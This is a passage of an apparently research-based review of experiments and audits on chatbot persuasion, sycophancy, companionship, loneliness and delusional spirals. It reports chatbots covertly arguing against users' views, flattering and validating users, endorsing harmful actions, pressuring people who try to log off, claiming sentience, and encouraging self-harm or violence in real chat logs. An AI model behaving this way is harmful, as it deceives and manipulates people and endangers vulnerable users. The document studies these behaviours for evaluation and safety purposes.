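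Chatbots have also improved relative to campaign videos. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than videos of 30 to 60 seconds. By August 2025, each of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested was more persuasive than the immigration video. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, note that the 3.9-point shift toward Harris was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier experiments. That comparison is looser, because the advertisements had different audiences. The chatbots also had more time. Conversations with Harris's chatbot took about six minutes. Minute for minute, video might well be more persuasive than chat.

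The human persuaders were all strangers. A doctor or a sister might be much more persuasive than a debater, and for many personal decisions they are the people a chatbot would replace. None of the rows compares a chatbot with a web search, the comparison a company using the availability defense usually has in mind.

### Getting people to listen

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion on people who didn't have to. They built a chatbot for everyday use, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them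 had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer users toward economic topics. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier chats offered more openings to bring up the policy saw more of these arguments but were no more persuaded.

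The researchers conclude that ordinary experiments probably overstate the political danger, which seems right in the case of a company that wants to influence voters quietly. They deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained, but users still rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A more aggressive chatbot would presumably have put off more users.

Personal decisions are different because the user raises the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot every night whether to stop taking a medicine gives it a new chance to persuade them each time, and wants to hear the answer. The difficulty of getting people to listen, which protects them from political persuasion, may hardly exist here. The political experiments don't show whether the effects of many such conversations would accumulate or whether the person would eventually stop listening.

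### Public claims and private arguments

Suppose again that a chatbot gives a patient 20 true claims for stopping her medicine, and that she would have found only 3 of them on her own. If each claim moved her by 0.30 points, as in the *Science* study, the chatbot would move her by 6 points, while her own reading would move her by 0.9. The 17 claims she would have missed account for 5.1 of the 6 points, even if all 20 are public. This is only an illustration, because the 0.30 figure comes from political persuasion and may not be causal.

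One of Velez and colleagues' side experiments shows the effect of selecting which points to present. Participants discussed social media with a chatbot that gave some of them a favorable view and others a balanced account of the benefits and drawbacks. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later. Both groups talked to an AI about the same subject, so neither the format nor the topic explains the difference. A company can't defend a one-sided answer just by showing that each statement in it is on the web, because the omitted statements are on the web too.

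False claims are a simpler problem for the defense, because a statistic the chatbot invented was never public. A company could argue that the person might have met a widely circulated falsehood elsewhere, but it could no longer say that it only passed on facts. In the *Science* study, the chatbots built for maximum persuasion made several false claims in a typical conversation. In the contest with experts, the people who talked to AI mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

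The same experiments also give the defense some support. If chatbots persuade people mainly with facts, and the facts are true and reasonably balanced, many of them end up better informed. The effects fade within months, and a short written message can achieve much of what a conversation does. So a company could fairly reply that a good leaflet would have persuaded the patient almost as well, but it would need some reason to think she would have read it.

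## Experiments on companionship and validation

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for a conclusion, but people who talk to a chatbot about a quarrel or a lonely evening usually want agreement or company. The availability defense doesn't cover either. In randomized experiments, agreement from a chatbot made people more certain they were right. Company from a chatbot relieved loneliness for the moment, but in the largest trial of daily use, chatbot users ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual.

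### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the main evidence on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. The study first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. It used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was wrong in a dispute, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as faking a former supervisor's signature.

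On the general requests, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The writers of the Reddit posts had all lost the vote, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 percent of the harmful actions.

The most quoted figure is that chatbots affirmed users 49 percent more often than humans did. According to Stanford University (2026), it covers the general requests and the Reddit posts. It seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and a ratio can't be calculated from zero. But the rates count only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model did so on 885 of the 3,027 general requests, so a user would have seen open endorsement in perhaps a quarter of all replies. The models tested are also older than the ones people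 use now.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them wrong. They read either a reply that affirmed what they had done or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the person's actions about as often as commercial models do or to disapprove of them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

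| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Each figure is the difference between the sycophantic and the disapproving version. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, which is unsurprising because they knew much more about the dispute than the chatbot did. Half a point out of seven is still a noticeable change for one short conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had talked to the disapproving version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had talked to the sycophantic one.

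These judgments depended on whether the reply took the participant's side. A friendly, humanlike tone made no detectable difference, and neither did telling participants that a human had written the reply. Sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so part of the effect may come from what they left out. A search engine couldn't have supplied that perspective, because no web page describes how someone's sister feels about a particular argument.

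Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more willing to come back for similar advice. This is a problem for Zhang's argument from competition, because if the sycophantic advice was worse, these users mistook it for better advice.

### Strangers, friends and a disapproving chatbot

Whether it was worse is less clear than the paper suggests. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, an earlier version of the same paper, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations so that people's beliefs could change, and about relatively minor conflicts to limit distress. Some participants who became more convinced that they were in the right may well have been correct.

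The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. A gap of 1.04 points could mean that the sycophantic version raised people's confidence by a point, that the disapproving version lowered it by a point, or some of both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and report that when they tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. A neutral version is therefore hard to build, but without one we can't tell how much of the effect was due to sycophancy.

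The 39 percent came from strangers who wrote popular Reddit answers or professional advice columns. Cheng and colleagues checked the Reddit results against the judgments of online crowd workers, who were also strangers. Tappin's objection that spouses and friends may flatter people just as much therefore still applies.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a chatbot's effect could depend on whom the user would otherwise have asked. Suppose the chatbot sides with the user in 87 percent of the cases where it takes a position, and each endorsement makes the user feel 1.04 points more in the right than disapproval would. If the user would otherwise have asked strangers, who endorse 39 percent of the time, the chatbot raises that feeling by an average of (0.87 − 0.39) × 1.04 = 0.50 points. If they would have asked a friend who endorses 75 percent of the time, the increase is only 0.12 points.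 The calculation assumes that approval from a friend has the same effect as approval from a chatbot. The experiment with the labels gives that assumption some support, although the supposed human in it was a stranger.

The objection about friends matters less to a company choosing between versions of its own chatbot. The lack of a neutral version is the more serious gap for that decision.

### Four weeks of conversations with ChatGPT

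Researchers can't measure the effects of daily chatbot use from a single conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI studied 981 people over four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person a way of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent socializing with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it.

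In the randomized part of the trial, neither the expressive voice nor the personal conversations had a statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end, but everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the improvement might have happened without one.

News coverage concentrated instead on the finding that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to heavy use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people chat more, but doesn't rule out changes during the study. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might have talked to the chatbot more and finished the month lonelier, even if the chatbot had helped. OpenAI describes these correlations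 as "not causal".

The paper's discussion section still describes some effects of voice and topic, such as greater loneliness after personal conversations at average levels of use. Those results come from analyses that adjust for time spent with the chatbot. People assigned to a voice chatbot spent more time with it, so the adjusted comparisons are no longer fully random. The safest reading of the trial is that small changes in the chatbot's manner made no detectable difference to people who used it for about five minutes a day. The trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night.

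### Fifteen minutes of company

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper later published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, provides the best-known evidence that AI companions can help people. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube videos or sitting alone with their thoughts. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

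| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Own thoughts | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The changes in every row except YouTube were statistically significant. In another group, the chatbot posed as a human, and loneliness fell by 9.9 points among the 32 people who believed it was human.

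The groups were small, and the researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey. They report that the results held when they included those people. The human partners were other paid participants, matched at random, whereas the researchers told the chatbot to be creative, interesting and very talkative. Still, the companion did as well as a stranger, and the people who used it felt less lonely than they had expected to.

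De Freitas and colleagues then asked people to talk for 15 minutes a day for a week to a version of the companion that remembered earlier conversations. Among the 314 people who finished, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. Loneliness after a conversation was about 5.5 points lower than in a control group of 362 people who only answered a daily survey. But loneliness declined over the week in both groups, and no more steeply among people with a companion. The benefit seems to have come from each conversation without building up from day to day. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the reductions as "momentary".

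That still has some value for a lonely person. The researchers also tested why the companion helped by comparing it with a chatbot that showed no empathy and one that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's conversational skill did. This suggests that the benefit came from how the chatbot related to people, which is also the source of the harm that critics worry about. Critics who argue that a chatbot's manner can hurt people even when its facts are harmless have to accept that its manner can also help them.

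The best-known evidence on people with clinical symptoms comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In 2025 the researchers reported results for 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group.

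A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on one know that help is coming and may put off looking for it elsewhere. It is also a realistic comparison for many patients, because therapists are scarce. The trial didn't show that Therabot was as good as a therapist. The researchers also designed Therabot for treatment and supervised its use, so the results don't carry over to a companion app whose maker earns money from time spent in the app.

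### Daily use over weeks

In a trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 students in their first semester spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another person were less lonely afterward, and chatting with Sam worked no better than writing in the journal.

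Sam was no worse than the journal either, and students reported less negative mood after talking to it. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggests that Sam couldn't offer students a chance to give support as well as receive it. There may be simpler explanations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend or introduce someone to other people, and that advantage should count if the question is what helps with loneliness. The researchers caution that students have many chances to meet people and that companions might be more useful to isolated older adults.

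The largest trial had a less favorable result. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group continued as usual. The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and reported more depressive feelings. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

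That combination could explain why short and long trials disagree. If pleasant conversations with a chatbot replace some time with other people, someone might feel better after each one and worse at the end of the month. Louis Fréget offered a similar guess to Osmonbekov, that a conversation may prolong brooding and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. The trial wasn't designed to test that explanation.

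The French study also measured the effect of asking people to confide in an AI, including many who would not have chosen to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. It concludes that emotional support from AI is better only when people choose it, but that receiving it shifts their later preferences about whom to turn to even when they didn't choose it. If choice makes this difference, the French result may overstate the harm to people who already like talking to chatbots. The change in preferences is harder to dismiss because it affects the baseline. A person who gets used to confiding in a chatbot may have fewer friends to fall back on a year later.

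Tappin proposed studying people who give up chatbots for a while, and a trial published in November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this. In the trial, 306 people stopped using AI for two weeks and 319 stopped for only one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group (β = −0.099, p = 0.028). A rise in satisfaction with social contact was just short of statistical significance.

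Of the trials, this one comes closest to the real counterfactual, because the participants filled the time with whatever they would do without AI. But they gave up every use of AI, including help with work, so the result isn't specifically about companionship. They also knew which group they were in, and people who feel virtuous about quitting something may report feeling better. The French participants knew they were in a study of AI, too. Even so, the results of asking people to talk to AI more and of asking them to stop altogether pointed in the same direction.

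Longer studies are observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. However, the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell before or after well-being did. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the student trial, found a link over 12 months between turning to chatbots for companionship and later loneliness. PsyPost reports that they urge caution about drawing strong conclusions from it.

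### Warmth and pressure to stay

Critics often worry that chatbots' friendliness makes them dangerous. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a May 2026 experiment that tested friendliness while holding the arguments fixed, which is close to the ideal test of the availability defense. In the experiment, 407 people in the United Kingdom considered a fictional decision about a city's flood barriers. They read an expert recommendation to set money aside for risks, decided whether to approve it, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prewritten arguments with everyone.

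Some participants got a warm assistant that praised their questions and used emojis. Some got explanations built around their job or hobbies (contextualization). The plain assistant persuaded people most. Confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less with warmth alone or contextualization alone than with the plain assistant. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature, alone or combined, had a detectable effect on decisions. In every group, 54 to 60 percent of people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

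This result favors the defense, since a friendlier delivery of the same arguments did no extra harm. But it was a fairly shallow test of friendliness. Participants had no personal stake in the fictional city, the conversation was short, and a greeting with an emoji is not much like months of affection. The assistant also didn't know what participants had decided, so it couldn't tell them they were right. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that tone hardly mattered, but endorsement mattered a lot. Both experiments suggest that, at least in a first conversation, agreement is a bigger risk than warmth.

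Companion apps can also pressure people who try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model play the user on six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In some replies, the companion implied that leaving would hurt it. In others, it pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

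A model played the user in this part of the research, so it shows how the apps behave but not how people react. The sensible baseline for a reply meant to make someone feel guilty about logging off is an ordinary goodbye from the same app, which the app's maker could provide with almost no effort.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

The table below lists what each trial compared the chatbot with. The figures in the first three rows are differences in average change between two groups in the 15-minute experiment.

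| Trial | Baseline | How chatbot users compared |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Own thoughts | Less lonely by 11.7 points |
| 15 minutes | YouTube | Less lonely by 3.7 points |
| 15 minutes | A stranger | About the same |
| One week | A daily survey | Less lonely just after chatting |
| Therabot, four weeks | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms |
| Students, two weeks | One-sentence journal | No less lonely |
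| Students, two weeks | A fellow student | Lonelier |
| French adults, four weeks | Life as usual | Lonelier |
| Giving up AI, two weeks | Two weeks without AI | Slightly lonelier |
| MIT and OpenAI, four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | No detectable difference |
| Conflict experiments | A disapproving chatbot | Surer of being right, less willing to make up |

Some of the disagreement between trials could come from timing rather than from whether the chatbot was compared with nothing or with people. The trials with the weakest baselines also tended to be the shortest, and to measure loneliness minutes after a conversation. The French trial used participants' ordinary lives as the baseline and measured the result after a month. The clearest evidence that the baseline matters comes from comparisons within a single experiment, where everything else stays the same. In the 15-minute experiment,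 the companion's advantage shrank from 11.7 points to nothing as the alternative improved. In the student trial, Sam did as well as the journal but worse than the fellow student.

For an individual, the right row depends on what they would otherwise be doing. A widower who sees nobody for weeks may be choosing between a chatbot and his own thoughts. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, although a decline alone doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A student in a dormitory has better options, such as talking to other students. A company that cites the 15-minute result for both people makes the same mistake as one that compares a year of nightly conversation with a web search.

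### What no trial can test

Researchers cannot ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot that encourages serious self-harm. Cheng and colleagues limited their study to minor conflicts because of a similar but less severe ethical concern.

These experiments provide no direct evidence about the most serious case, a person in despair. A chatbot that makes someone half a point less willing to apologize to a colleague might have a much larger effect on such a person, who may have nobody else to contradict it. The effect might also be smaller, because people may be harder to sway about whether to live than about a quarrel. The experiments also don't show whether the effects of validation add up over months, since the longest trial lasted four weeks, or whether people who are already unwell respond like the paid volunteers who took part.

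Even without the ethical problem, a large trial that found no serious harm could miss a rare one that affects many people across all users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's encouragement doubled the yearly rate of some catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 people to 2 in 10,000. A trial as large as the French one, with about 6,200 people in each group, would average 0.6 cases in one group and 1.2 in the other after a full year. That difference would be indistinguishable from chance, but the same increase among 100 million users would mean 10,000 additional cases a year.

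Researchers have some ways around this. They can send dangerous messages to a chatbot with no real person involved, as Cheng and colleagues did with their list of harmful actions, which included self-harm. Such tests can't show what a reader would do after seeing the chatbot's reply. Researchers can also reduce encouragement instead of adding it. A company could randomly give some users a version that agrees with them less readily and suggests calling a friend more often, then compare how the two groups fare. Only the companies have enough users to detect rare outcomes this way, and they would need to find out what happened to people after the conversations ended. They would also have to stop the trial early if the more agreeable version was hurting people.

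## Chat logs and audits of deployed chatbots

The experiments show that a chatbot's agreement and company can affect people, but they don't measure how often deployed chatbots behave this way. In the logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them, most of the chatbot's messages flattered or affirmed the user. In a week of ordinary Claude use, by contrast, fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, and most users in these risky conversations had sought validation.

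Researchers and companies study deployed chatbots in three ways. Researchers can collect real conversations and code them, marking every message that shows a particular behavior, such as discouraging self-harm. These logs show what a chatbot wrote to an actual person, but researchers mostly depend on volunteers to provide them. Researchers can also invent the user's side of a conversation and test how chatbots reply. This puts nobody in danger, but a simulated user can't react as a real person would. Finally, a company can search its own traffic and publish the totals. These statistics cover more people than the other two methods but in less detail, and outsiders can't check them.

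*The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, released by Renwen Zhang and colleagues in 2024, is an early example of coding chatbot conversations. It presents a taxonomy of harmful companion behavior based on excerpts that users of the companion app Replika had posted online. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because excerpts can't show how a conversation developed and newer studies have whole logs.

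### Nineteen people's conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that a chatbot harmed them. One of the 19 died by suicide. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking, so the study describes bad cases and can't show how common they are.

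The researchers defined 28 behaviors, used a Gemini model to look for them in every message, and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. The model agreed with the majority of the human raters 78 percent of the time. Two researchers also read every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent.

| What the user had written | What the chatbot did | Share |
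|---|---|---|
| Anything | Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
| Anything | Implied that it was sentient | 21.2% |
| Suicidal thoughts | Acknowledged the painful feelings | 66.2% |
| Suicidal thoughts | Discouraged self-harm or pointed to help | 56.4% |
| Suicidal thoughts | Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |
| Violent thoughts | Discouraged violence | 16.7% |
| Violent thoughts | Encouraged or facilitated violence | 33.3% or 17% |

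The paper gives both figures in the last row. The chatbots encouraged violence twice as often as they discouraged it according to the first figure, and about equally often according to the second. The paper also gives the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy as more than 70 percent in one place and more than 80 percent in another. Both percentages probably sound worse than they should, because the paper counts summarizing what the user has just said as a form of sycophancy, and any good listener does that.

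Some of the flattery was unrequested. When one user brought up an idea about stillness and machine sentience, the chatbot called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy." Conversations also changed over time. Another user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. An investigator who only checked whether each fact was on the web would miss both the flattery and the change.

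The chatbots sometimes followed the user's lead, though. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages. Romantic interest from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic.

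### Who influenced whom

A skeptic could say that these users would have become delusional anyway, and that the chatbot only gave the delusion its content, as radio and television did for earlier generations. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this idea on a nearly identical set of logs. They built a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. Each earlier message contributes

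b × e^(−λt)

where b is the initial strength of its influence, t is the number of turns since then, and λ is how fast the influence fades. The contributions add up on the log-odds scale, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds.

| Influence | Initial strength (b) | Turns until half is gone | Average influence during the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
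| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users tended to start the delusional talk, and chatbots tended to keep it going. A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but after three turns its influence had dropped from 5.68 to about 0.06. The chatbot's influence on the user started out much weaker but lasted longer. On average, it raised the odds of a delusional message by about 46 percent, nearly the same as the influence of the user's own earlier messages. The chatbot's own earlier endorsements of delusions had the largest effect, about tripling the odds that it would endorse one again.

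Mehta and colleagues' model fitted the logs significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence against the skeptic, but it isn't conclusive, because the chatbot's earlier messages can help predict the user's later ones without causing them. If a user is becoming manic, for example, the chatbot's replies may reflect signs of this that a yes-or-no label on the user's messages misses. The replies would then help predict the next delusional message even if they had no effect on it.

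A chatbot might be able to sustain a false belief using only true statements. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A sycophantic chatbot could still lead this user into a delusional spiral by presenting only the facts that supported the user's suspicion.

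In an invented example, a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a coworker is trying to get him fired. A chatbot points out five true facts, each twice as likely if she is plotting against him as if she isn't. If he takes them for a fair sample of the evidence, his odds double five times to 32 to 9, or about 78 percent. Five equally strong facts on the other side, which could be just as easy to find in his inbox, would have brought him back to 10 percent.

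### The same conversation with a different chatbot

Researchers can find out what another chatbot would have written, although chat logs don't show how the user would have fared with it. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 participants. Each model wrote a reply to the user's latest message, and a judge model scored the reply for 16 behaviors. The figures are percentages of replies.

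| Behavior | Original chatbot | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62.2 | 35.5 | about 21 |
| Delusional | 86.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| Romantic, or claiming a friendship | 67.0 | 36.0 | 11.1 |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7 | 6.7 | under 1 |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies too, so the drop from the first column to the second isn't progress. The researchers chose these stretches because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so a second attempt would look better on average even from the same model. The original chatbot may also have had memories of earlier conversations, which the replay left out. The difference between the two replays is still large, and it is a fairer measure of improvement.

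Other models did less well. One version of Grok gave delusional replies about 70 percent of the time. Newer models weren't always better than older ones. For example, GPT-4o did worse on delusions than its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo, at 32.3 percent.

The replays are also the clearest evidence that the length of a conversation matters. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. Some of the effect of length remained after they accounted for how the chatbot had behaved in those messages. A web page doesn't change because someone has been reading it for hours, so a search engine is a poor baseline for this kind of failure.

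This evidence is useful to a company choosing between versions of its product, because the user's words stay the same and only the chatbot changes. It is weaker evidence about harm, since each model replied to someone who had already spent a long time with the original chatbot, and nobody knows how that person would have answered the new reply.

### How common it is in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar behavior in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. So that no person had to read the conversations, the four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, had a Claude model rate their potential for "disempowerment", which meant distorting someone's picture of reality, replacing their value judgments with the chatbot's, or leading them to hand over personal decisions.

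Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. A company that reports a single average for all its traffic could therefore understate the risk to people seeking personal advice.

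These are mostly estimates of what could happen, and signs that it had happened were rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and sometimes acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting someone. In about another 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretting it. The true rates could be higher, since people don't always tell a chatbot how things went.

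When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by validating what the user already believed, and rarely by outright fabrication. This is consistent with treating relational harm as separate from informational harm, but not with the picture of a chatbot pressing encouragement on people who never asked for it. Most users in these conversations sought validation and built on it, and the distortion typically grew as they did so. Still, someone who asks "am I crazy?" is asking for an honest answer, not just agreement.

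Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This matches the sycophancy experiments and is another reason to doubt that unhappy customers will correct the problem. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the increase came from changes in the model, the users or the kind of people who leave feedback.

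OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates may change significantly.

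None of these percentages measures what ChatGPT did. A library could find that some of its visitors were in despair without having caused it. OpenAI also reported that an update had cut undesirable replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 percent, but it didn't publish the rate before or after, so readers can't tell whether few or many such replies remained.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe replies improved by 50 percent in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm where the risk emerged over one long conversation. It has no new prevalence figures, but it explains that a request can look ordinary by itself and mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. That seems right, and it makes it harder to defend each answer separately on the ground that its facts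 were public.

### Detecting risk in a single reply

A company can't see most of the harm its chatbot might cause. The same affectionate message could comfort one person and deepen another's isolation, and the effect might take months to appear. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, therefore proposes detecting behaviors that could plausibly lead to harm and tracking how they build up. Its detector checks the chatbot's replies for eight such behaviors.

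| Risk factor | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Says it has inner experience or wants to go on existing |
| Claiming human experience | Describes a childhood, a family or other life events as its own |
| Claiming a body | Says it has physical sensations or is somewhere in the room |
| Claiming emotions | Says it has real feelings or personal wishes |
| Reinforcing attachment | Asks the user to stay or return for its own sake |
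| Replacing people | Presents itself as better than human relationships, or a substitute for them |
| Promising agreement | Commits to taking the user's side whatever the evidence |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Helps the user to monitor or expose someone else |

The best detector works in two steps. A lightweight classifier picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks them. The detector flags a reply only if both agree. On test replies that a person had labeled, an average of 86 percent of its flags were correct, and it found 76 percent of the real cases. Most of the replies used to build it came from artificial conversations, and a single person did the labeling.

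The detector flagged 14.9 percent of the chatbot replies in the DelusionEval conversations. After flagging a risk factor, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times more likely than usual to flag the same one in the next reply. In a sample of general chats, the paper reports that the detector flagged 1.5 percent of replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4 percent. These two numbers may be swapped, because the detector should flag nothing that the language model rejects. Either way, these behaviors were at least about ten times as common in the delusional conversations, which the researchers had chosen partly for such behavior.

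The list of risk factors includes promising to agree with someone whatever happens but omits simply agreeing with them every night, a gap that matters here. Akpinar and colleagues say the list isn't exhaustive, and they leave it to later research to find out which patterns predict harm.

### Simulated users

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, April 2026) tested whether chatbots use persuasion when nobody has asked them to. The researchers simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. The conversations started from questions people had posted on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and things they wanted explained. In some conversations, but not others, the researchers explicitly told the chatbots to persuade.

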